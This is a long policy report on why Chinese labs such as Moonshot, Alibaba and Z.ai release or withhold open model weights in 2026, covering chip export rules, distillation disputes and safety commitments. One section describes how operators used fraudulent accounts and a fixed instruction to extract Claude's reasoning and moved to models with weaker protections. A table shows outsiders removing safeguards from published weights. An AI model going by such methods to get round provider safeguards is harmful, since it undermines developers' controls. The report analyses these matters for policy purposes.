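The average also hides large differences between skills. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of command-line work, Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 67 per cent, the highest score of any model at the launch of version 5. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 37 per cent, compared with 68 for Claude Opus 5.5. A Chinese lab can therefore be at the frontier in work that companies pay for and still be far behind overall. K3.1 Pro came first among open models and thirteenth overall in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how people's real sessions with AI agents turn out, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi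 K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

An open model's lag in months is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Using Artificial Analysis data, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to as little as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. It also found a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's average covers the best open models from any country, so it only approximates the lag of Chinese labs.

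In July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had cut a gap of six to eight months to "a matter of weeks" (Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). By late November, Tom's Hardware was estimating that the gap could reach nine months, and it cited an Epoch comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3 was not the best Chinese model by then, so the comparison overstates the gap for China as a whole.

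If the trend of early 2026 had continued, open models would have caught up by now. Dborin's post *Prediction*, on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, forecast that they would catch up on 3 December 2026. In late November Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind, so the forecast looks badly off.

### How the explanations fit the releases of 2026

If open release is a catch-up strategy, a lab should close its models as it nears the lead. But Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max when it was about five points behind the leader and closed Qwen4-Max when it was at least 18 behind. Even if half of the increase in the gap comes from the harder index, Alibaba had not moved closer to the lead.

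Alibaba's earlier closed models also trailed. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, from January, lagged behind its peers at agentic work, and Qwen3.7-Max ranked seventh on the index in May, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. The only Max model that Alibaba published was probably the closest to the American leaders.

Alibaba may also have stopped publishing its best model well before November. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the model's September update as proprietary. If that update counts as Alibaba's flagship, the period when Alibaba's and Moonshot's flagships were both open shrinks from about twelve weeks to three. The update also came before Cohere's October report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so worries about that incident cannot explain why Alibaba kept the update closed.

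The comparison between the two companies is equally hard to reconcile with the argument. In November Moonshot published its model, while Alibaba withheld one that scored lower. If closeness to the frontier determined when a company stopped releasing its models openly, Moonshot should have stopped first.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro even though it led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and scored almost the same as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on the coding test DeepSWE. This counts against one possible defense of the catch-up explanation, which is that labs care about particular markets and not about an average score. On that view, Alibaba may consider itself at the frontier where it matters commercially, because it says that Qwen4-Max beats Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on DeepSWE.

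Perhaps labs stop releasing their models openly once they lead within China, even if they trail the global frontier. Anthropic does not offer its services in China, so Chinese labs compete there mainly with each other. Qwen3.7-Max fits this explanation, since it was among the top Chinese models and stayed closed, but Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro do not.

The catch-up argument could still be right about labs that reach the lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, which fits the argument, and no Chinese company has yet had a clear overall lead to protect. The 2026 releases are evidence against the idea that Chinese labs close gradually as they catch up. But they involve only a handful of decisions by two companies, so a few more flagship models could change that conclusion.

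Access to hardware better explains why the two companies acted differently. Moonshot could not serve all its customers in July, so other hosts brought it users it would otherwise have turned away. Alibaba owns one of China's largest clouds, so it gains much less from having other companies host its models, and it competes directly with some of those companies. The main difficulty with this explanation is that Alibaba already had that cloud in August, when it published Qwen3.8-Max.

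Moonshot's need for outside hardware may also have eased by the autumn. It priced K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3, and companies that are turning customers away don't usually cut prices. Moonshot published the weights anyway, so either its capacity was still tight or it had other reasons to release them by then.

Competition is the most plausible reason for Alibaba's August release, which came soon after Moonshot promised to open K3. But the pressure to open Qwen4-Max should have been just as strong in November, when K3.1 Pro was already on Hugging Face. Alibaba may have decided that it gained too little from opening a Max model to do it again, since hardly anyone could run the weights. It is hard to tell whether Alibaba has lost users by keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Tom's Hardware reports that the model has been less popular with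 users than its predecessors, but the reasons may have nothing to do with its licence.

The pressure to stay open is stronger for small models, which developers can run on their own machines and replace in an afternoon. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, now has the same index score as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 20. Baidu also published the weights of a lower-cost model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If Alibaba stopped publishing small models, developers could switch to other companies' models.

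The cloud explanation fits this split better than it fits open release in general. A small open model attracts developers, and some of them become Alibaba's cloud customers. Almost everyone who wants to use a model with 2.4 trillion parameters has to rent the hardware, and they can rent it from a competing cloud unless Alibaba keeps the weights closed.

Engineers' convictions explain steady behaviour better than sudden changes. They may partly explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek keep publishing, but Alibaba's engineers are unlikely to have started believing in open flagships in August and stopped by November.

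### Meta closed its flagship while it was behind

Meta is the closest American parallel to Alibaba. After publishing its Llama models, it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, when it was behind the frontier. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of its index in September, the later Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, five points below the joint leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, according to the newsletter The Code.

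A change in how Meta makes money may explain more than its rank does. In a 2024 letter defending open release, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue. In the terms of the example above, R was close to zero. By November 2026 Meta was charging $0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks. Once Meta was selling access itself, other companies' free hosting of its models cost it revenue.

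Meta did not abandon open weights, however, and released Muse Glimmer as an open model in August 2026. The Business Times counts Meta's new open models among the American responses to Chinese competition. Meta and Alibaba now have much the same arrangement, with a closed flagship and other models open, and neither was leading when it adopted it. Companies with large businesses outside AI may be able to afford an open flagship for a while, and may drop it when they start selling the model seriously.

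### Revenue and stock listings

A lab can come under pressure to earn more whether it is leading or trailing its competitors. Training costs keep rising, and investors may ask why a company gives away the product it sells. If this pressure is what leads labs to stop releasing models openly, we should see them withhold their flagships around the time they raise money or go public, even when they are far behind.

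Moonshot has not done so yet. In October it completed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, and it aims to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It published the K3.1 Pro weights a few weeks after that round and a few months before the planned listing. At least some investors were evidently willing to pay a high price for a company with an open flagship.

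Moonshot also sells services that a download doesn't include, such as K3.1 Pro Highspeed, which gives the same answers two to three times as fast for twice the price. A company that hosts the model itself would have to build an equally fast service to compete. These services and the licence fees from large hosts give Moonshot a way to increase its income without withholding the model.

The other start-ups, Z.ai and MiniMax, have also kept releasing open models since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai has released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and in late October IT之家 counted GLM-5.3 among the models with published weights. MiniMax openly released its H3 video model in August.

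Open release may even help a young company before it goes public, because free weights spread its models faster and it wants to show investors rapid adoption. Once listed, it has to publish regular results, and shareholders can compare its income with that of other companies selling the same model. Moonshot will be a useful test of this in 2027, when it launches its first flagship as a listed company.

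Alibaba needs a different explanation, because its shares have traded for years and it had no model business to take public. Its chip unit, T-Head, has filed to list in Hong Kong, but T-Head sells chips and so has little obvious reason to want Qwen closed.

Protecting API income is a more likely motive for Alibaba, but its low prices make even that uncertain. Qwen4-Max's output price is less than half that of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Other hosts would have struggled to undercut that by much, so Alibaba may have had little direct revenue to lose to them. It had more to gain by bringing customers to its own cloud, where they also pay for storage, databases and coding tools.

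## How chip limits and American pressure affect releases

In late November 2026, Z.ai was still training its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027 if the company lost its overseas computing power. People familiar with the two companies said that American measures were slowing them down. Chinese labs may therefore release few open flagships in early 2027 even if none of them has changed its mind about openness.

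American pressure can also affect whether a lab gives away the weights of a finished model, because sanctions and bans would change what the lab gains by doing so.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Exporting Nvidia's H100 chips to China has required an American licence since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as this business grew. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

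On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips with a rule titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. If a centre that already has the chips later takes on such a customer, its operator or owner also needs a licence.

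National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. Linked data centres that share work count as one, so a lab can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run across sites.

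By a rough calculation, a lab below the threshold could still train a model of DeepSeek R1's size, but a new flagship would be out of date before it was ready. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that, so 750 H100s would manage about 3 × 10¹⁷. Training a model of R1's size, with 37 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 12 weeks. A model with 95 billion active parameters, like Qwen3.8-Max, would take about 22 months, assuming 30 trillion tokens.

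Under the rule, the bureau will consider licence applications case by case, and data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.) Shipments to the four South-east Asian countries and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.

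Some labs are more exposed to American chip limits than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors.

Alibaba had finished Qwen4-Max and opened a preview on 11 November, several days before the US government published the rule, so its exposure does not explain why it kept the model closed.

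### The dispute over distillation

Labs often distil their own models into smaller versions, but American companies object to competitors secretly training on their models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the most detailed accusations.

Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of secretly using its Claude models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. The operators used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic attributed a further 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and 3.4 million to Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and linked part of the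 attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

To stop this, Anthropic looks for unusual account behavior and closes accounts it links to a campaign. The instruction shared by the Alibaba-linked accounts helped it identify them as one operation, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). In March, Anthropic also began secretly checking for signs such as Chinese time zones, but it dropped the checks after a researcher discovered them, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* (2026).

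In July, Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited original changes to the model's architecture. That was two months before Anthropic published its figures, so the denial does not address them. Both accounts could be partly true, since Moonshot could have improved the architecture and also trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic holds the account records and has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't tell from the number of exchanges how much those exchanges improved any Chinese model.

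Some labs seem to have switched to other sources of data because of the defences. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on distilling from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, because its protections were harder to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

Brookings researcher Kyle Chan expects the defences to have an effect sooner than limits on computing power. He told VOA that the defences mainly hinder post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks between major releases. Limits on computing power matter more for pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities.

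If American models become harder to distil, open Chinese models may become more useful for other Chinese labs to distil. A lab that publishes its flagship would then help its closest competitors more than before, which is a reason to keep the weights private. No lab has given this as its reason for closing a model.

### Why GLM-5.5 is late and Kimi K4 may be

The main account of the delays is a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

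The rule probably did not cause the missed November date, because it took effect only on the 19th and gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would have been due around January 2027. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six-month gap between major releases could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, and estimated that K4 might arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot rents the computers it trains on, generally prefers foreign providers, and could not find enough capacity in China to replace them.

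Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information, and has stepped up efforts to rent capacity in Europe. However, a European data centre using American chips needs a licence above the same threshold. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

The estimate for K4 is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it assumes that Moonshot loses all its foreign capacity. Companies that are behind schedule also have an obvious reason to blame Washington. But these sources describe labs struggling to train their models, and nothing they told Reuters suggests that either lab has decided to keep its next flagship closed.

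Slower training could still influence that decision later. If Moonshot launches one flagship a year instead of two, it has to earn money from each model for longer, so it gives up more revenue by releasing one for free. But a company with too few chips to serve its customers benefits when other hosts run its model. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule also covers data-centre customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. A host that downloads free weights and serves its own customers appears to fall outside that description, which would make open release one of the few ways for a Chinese lab to reach many foreign users.

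### American threats after Kimi K3

After Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, senior US officials said they would investigate Chinese companies for distilling American models and might impose sanctions over stolen intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce described and rejected these threats on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

Different kinds of sanctions would affect open release differently. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, on its Entity List, a blacklist that restricts what suppliers can sell to a company. The listing made it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology but did not forbid Americans from using its models. Z.ai published GLM-4.5 later that year and has released open models since.

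Limits on government use of Chinese models would remove a narrow group of customers. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would generally keep federal agencies from using AI made by companies in China and other rival states. Private companies could still use Chinese models, although government contractors might drop them to be safe.

A ban on the models themselves would have much larger effects. A bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China. The day after K3's weights came out, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the model had revived Silicon Valley's argument about such bans.

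Many American companies opposed restrictions. More than two dozen, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and nearly 200 start-ups warned the White House that losing access to Chinese ones would cripple hundreds of businesses. *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), an opinion column in the state newspaper China Daily, cites both letters and attacks Anthropic for favouring tighter controls. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he has never advocated a ban on open weights.

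The Commerce Ministry used the start-ups' letter in its reply. It called the distillation charges baseless, said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised "all measures necessary" against any action that harmed Chinese interests. By releasing weights for free, Chinese labs had won Beijing allies among American businesses, and Beijing would lose some of them if the labs stopped. Even so, in October the Chinese government proposed its own export controls on the most capable models.

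Moonshot published K3's weights on the day of the ministry's statement, which was the date it had promised. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max two weeks later. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of systematically mining American models. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro in November. So far, threats have not stopped Moonshot from releasing open models, but the United States has not tried a ban.

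### How sanctions could push labs either way

If American customers could no longer pay a Chinese lab, the lab would lose API income from abroad. It would then have less revenue to protect by keeping its models closed, and releasing free weights might be its only way to keep foreign users. If those customers also could not legally run the model, the lab would lose most of the foreign reputation and adoption it gains from openness.

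The table applies this to the mid-sized lab in the earlier example, which would earn $500 million a year from a closed model. Sixty per cent of that revenue and two thirds of the gains from opening the model are assumed to come from countries that join the sanctions. All these figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative example, $ million a year | No sanctions | Foreign customers cannot pay the lab | Foreign customers cannot use the model at all |
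|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue if the model stays closed | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Gain from opening | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| Loss to other hosts, at 30% of revenue | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Loss from copied methods | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Net result of opening | −80 | +10 | −70 |

Blocking payments to a Chinese lab gives it a reason to release its model openly, but banning the model removes that reason. The effect of a ban would depend largely on how many countries joined it. If only America banned the model, the lab could still reach users in Europe, Japan and South-east Asia, and might want even more to become the standard choice there.

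Large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to K3, and sanctions could prevent American ones from signing it. If so, Moonshot would have to drop that condition or lose those hosts. Switching to a permissive licence soon after sanctions would be good evidence that Moonshot valued foreign users more than the fees from these agreements.

### How to tell a late model from a withheld one

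To separate the two, it helps to ask whether the developer is already selling the model through an API, whether it has finished training the model, and whether it has given a date for releasing the weights.

| Model and date | Sold through an API? | Training finished? | Date for the weights? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 20 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, 27 July | Short delay |
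| GLM-5.5, late November 2026 | No | No, according to Reuters' source | No | Not ready |
| Kimi K4, late November 2026 | No | No sign of it | No | Not ready |
| Qwen4-Max, late November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Withheld |

API sales are the easiest sign to check. If a company sells the public access to a model through an API, the model is good enough to release in some form, and a chip shortage is no longer a convincing reason to withhold the weights, because uploading them takes very little computing power. The company may still need a week or two to help hosts run a very large model, as Moonshot said it did with K3.

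Before a launch, outsiders can rarely confirm that a model has finished training. A lab could finish a model and use it only internally, and it would look unfinished to everyone else. If a lab published test results or gave a private preview, and months then passed without a release, that would be a warning sign.

A staged release like GLM-5.3's is hard to classify until the weights appear if the lab gives no date for them. If Z.ai starts selling GLM-5.5 in early 2027 without giving a date for the weights and still hasn't published them a few months later, American chip rules may explain why the model was late, but not why its weights are unavailable.

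## What Chinese companies promised in the 2024 safety commitments

A developer may also keep a finished model closed because it has promised not to release anything too dangerous. In May 2024, Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, joined an international safety pledge at a summit in Seoul, and 17 companies signed a Chinese pledge that December. Only the Seoul pledge obliges a company to withhold a model, and its Chinese signatories do not appear to have published the limits they would use to decide when to do so.

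### The Seoul pledge

Each company that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, set thresholds for them, and assess its frontier models before deploying them. If a model's risk reaches a threshold, the company must reduce it with safeguards. If no safeguard is good enough, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

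Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined three days before the Paris summit, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed by June 2026, and Moonshot was not on the list after the February 2025 additions.

The American testing organisation METR tracks which companies have published the safety frameworks they promised. Its undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that have not. An earlier copy put Nvidia in the same group. Nvidia signed on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI and has since published its framework, so signing late is a poor excuse for the other two not publishing theirs.

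Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it had no official framework yet. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. However, Z.ai co-wrote the 2026 risk framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues, and it could keep its Seoul promise by adopting a similar framework with its own limits.

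Z.ai could also argue that the pledge doesn't yet apply to its models. The pledge covers only "frontier" AI, which it defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared new reasoning models from DeepSeek and Moonshot with OpenAI's o1, which it considered significantly less powerful than OpenAI's newer o3. The best Chinese model still trailed the leader by a wide margin in late November 2026. On a strict reading, a Chinese signatory could have published every flagship so far without breaking the pledge, and would have to withhold a dangerous model only once it had caught up with the most advanced models. But the deadline for publishing a framework applied however capable a company's models were.

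### The Chinese industry alliance's commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), founded in 2017, brings together China's large technology companies and universities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its secretariat. The alliance had tried something similar in May 2019 with a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline, which New America's *Translation* (2019) calls relatively general.

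In December 2024 the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) published six commitments. Signatories promise to put someone in charge of safety and set up a specialist team, to test models before releasing or updating them, and to protect training data and users' data. They also promise to secure their infrastructure, tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks, and research the dangers of newer systems such as agents and robots.

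The first 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot was not among them, although it may have joined later.

CAICT and several partners presented a revised version of the commitments in Shanghai in July 2025. The Chinese security site Secrss (2025) reprinted it with CAICT's announcement. The revision adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and extends the sixth to cover misuse. Companies are now supposed to study how people could abuse AI in frontier fields and prevent such abuse "in high-risk scenarios".

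The companies may not have accepted the new wording. The Future of Life Institute treats the July 2025 text as an update to the commitments that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had signed. But a reader commenting on AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* wrote that this second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed. If the reader is right, the companies have not yet promised to prevent misuse.

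### What a signatory has to do before release

| | Seoul pledge, May 2024 | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Revised Chinese text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general | AI models in general |
| Publishing weights | No specific rule | "Appropriate" safety measures | Same |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines set by the company | Same |
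| Before release | Assess the risks and the safeguards | Red-team the model | Same |
| Preventing misuse | Part of the risk assessment | No explicit duty | Assess and prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios |
| If the model exceeds a limit | Reduce the risk or do not deploy | No rule | No rule |
| Who checks | The company, which explains any outside role | No named body | No named body, but CAICT plans tests |
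| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

AI Frontiers wrote that the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. The two cover similar subjects, but the most important difference for this report is that a company can find a serious danger during testing, record it and publish the weights anyway without breaking any of the six Chinese commitments. The Chinese commitments are stricter in one respect, because they require red-teaming (having experts attack a model to find its weaknesses) before any release or update, even of a small model far from the frontier.

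The Chinese text is also the only one with a rule on open release, in which companies promise to take "corresponding" safety measures when they open-source a model. This could mean filtering the training data, testing whether outsiders can remove the safeguards, or just adding a warning to the download page. The baselines are equally loose, since each company sets them to fit its own practical needs. Shanghai AI Lab's framework has more specific red lines, but signatories did not promise to follow it.

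The only mention of weights in the Seoul pledge is that companies should protect unreleased ones from theft, but publishing a model's weights almost certainly counts as deploying it. The pledge also lets companies consider the "deployment context" when they set thresholds, so the same model could be acceptable to offer through an API but not as a download.

### An open flagship that fails a cyber test

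Suppose a lab plans to publish a flagship model and tests whether the model can break into simulated company networks. The lab has decided not to deploy a model that takes over more than 10 per cent of them. The 10 per cent figure is illustrative, and neither text sets a limit like this.

| Illustrative example | Networks taken over | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| API with filters and account checks | 5% | Yes |
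| Published weights, after outsiders remove the safeguards | 25% | No |
| Weights with hacking skills suppressed after training, once outsiders fine-tune them | 20% | No |
| Weights of a version trained on filtered data, once outsiders fine-tune them | 9% | Yes |

Under the Seoul pledge, the lab could sell access through its API but could not publish the original weights. Suppressing the hacking skills after training would not be enough to allow publication. The lab could publish the version trained on filtered data if it stayed within the limit after fine-tuning. The pledge therefore leads an open-weight developer to keep its flagship model closed or release a version with reduced capabilities more often than to release nothing.

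The AIIA commitments would require the lab to red-team the model before publishing it, but not necessarily to run this test, since their list of priorities for large models covers general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and uses such as education, healthcare and finance. If the lab ran the test anyway, it would have to tell users about the risk and take "appropriate" measures, but it could then publish any of the four versions. Releasing the original weights would be harder to defend under the July 2025 text, because the lab would also have promised to prevent dangerous misuse, though the text sets no figure for judging whether the lab had kept that promise.

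A company that signed the Seoul commitments but never set a risk threshold has broken its promise to publish a framework. All three Chinese signatories may be in this position. Outsiders cannot show that any particular release breaks such a company's promise not to deploy models whose risks exceed its threshold, because there is no threshold to compare the release against.

### How independent reviewers grade the companies

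The Future of Life Institute's index is the fullest assessment of Chinese companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3). A company's score in each area is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six area scores.

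| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest overall) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B | B+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | D− | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F | D− |

Companies outside China also scored badly on this measure. France's Mistral came last with 0.33, and xAI got 0.65. But two of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, have slipped since the winter 2025 edition, when both had a D.

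The F grades for risk assessment are the most relevant to release decisions, because all three companies had promised to test their models before releasing them. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, which their testing commitment allows. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses too little. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, so their scores are based on even less information.

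The companies seem to have done better at setting up safety teams. Z.ai reported a Safety Center where more than ten technical staff work on immediate product safety. Alibaba has one team working on the Qwen models and another on the company's wider security. The reviewers gave both companies a little credit for this, and praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

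Reviewers gave companies almost no credit for signing the commitments. One dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference". Publishing a real framework would raise a company's score more, but only slightly. If Z.ai raised its framework grade from D− to Meta's C−, it would gain one point in one of six areas, and its overall score would rise by about 0.17, to 1.05.

Z.ai's other survey answers are more encouraging. It says it can roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, and that it has rehearsed an emergency in the past year. Neither would help with weights that people have already downloaded. Z.ai also says it has a written policy of telling regulators if a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if it never releases the model. It has not published that threshold, so outsiders can't tell when the policy would apply.

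These scores describe the companies as of early June 2026. That August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, which was closer to the process in the Seoul pledge than anything the reviewers had seen from the company.

Publishing a framework would not guarantee much either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54 per cent. The commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

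According to the same anonymous reader's comment on AI Frontiers, DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed in China in July 2025, seven months after signing, how they had carried out the AIIA commitments. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, and even a real disclosure would be the companies' own account. CAICT announced that month that it would work with signatories on further disclosure and on testing their claims. Outsiders would learn much more from published test results than from another company statement.

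### Whether the promises have any force

The best argument for taking the Chinese commitments seriously is that the government is closely connected to them. CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general, and his institute answers to the industry ministry. A company that ignored its commitments would do so in view of people who advise its regulators. Companies therefore have more reason to comply than they would with a foreign pledge, especially start-ups that need official approval for their products.

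Voluntary documents also matter more in Chinese AI policy than the word "voluntary" suggests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes national guidance and voluntary standards as the most notable developments of 2024. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", and the AIIA commitments followed five months later. In January 2026 CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* proposed a practical framework for safety governance across the industry, arguing that companies urgently needed a systematic guide. If officials wanted a binding rule on open release, they could start from the clause that companies have already accepted and define what "appropriate" measures are.

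The Shanghai and Shenzhen rules that require risk assessments for high-risk systems do not directly apply to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, according to the Future of Life Institute. The national standard on AI risk management, which covers malicious use and loss of control, is voluntary. The institute's reviewers also thought the companies relied too much on the state, and described deferring entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

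American companies' behaviour gives the Chinese signatories even less reason to feel bound. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published frameworks before or after Seoul, but all four have since weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese lab that published a risky flagship model could point out that its rivals had loosened their promises too.

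Signing the 2024 commitments does not predict what Chinese labs did in 2026. Moonshot signed neither set of commitments, yet it weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before release. Alibaba signed only the Chinese commitments, which would have allowed it to publish Qwen4-Max, but it kept the model closed. Z.ai signed both but published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell what test result would have led it to withhold GLM-5.3's weights.

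## Shanghai AI Lab's risk thresholds and what they imply for release

A Chinese company that wanted to set risk thresholds could build on existing frameworks. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and a second version in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai added the companion framework for open-weight models, by Tse and colleagues.

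A company that applied the framework strictly would probably have to hold back some models that Chinese labs now publish. A model that has crossed a yellow line but no red line is in the yellow zone, and its developer should offer it only under extra controls. Most of those controls stop working once the weights are public.

### From risk to release decision

AI45Lab, the website that carries the lab's framework documents, lists six parts of the procedure: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. A developer starts by working out how its model could do serious harm. The framework groups these risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks such as AI agents colluding in fraud.

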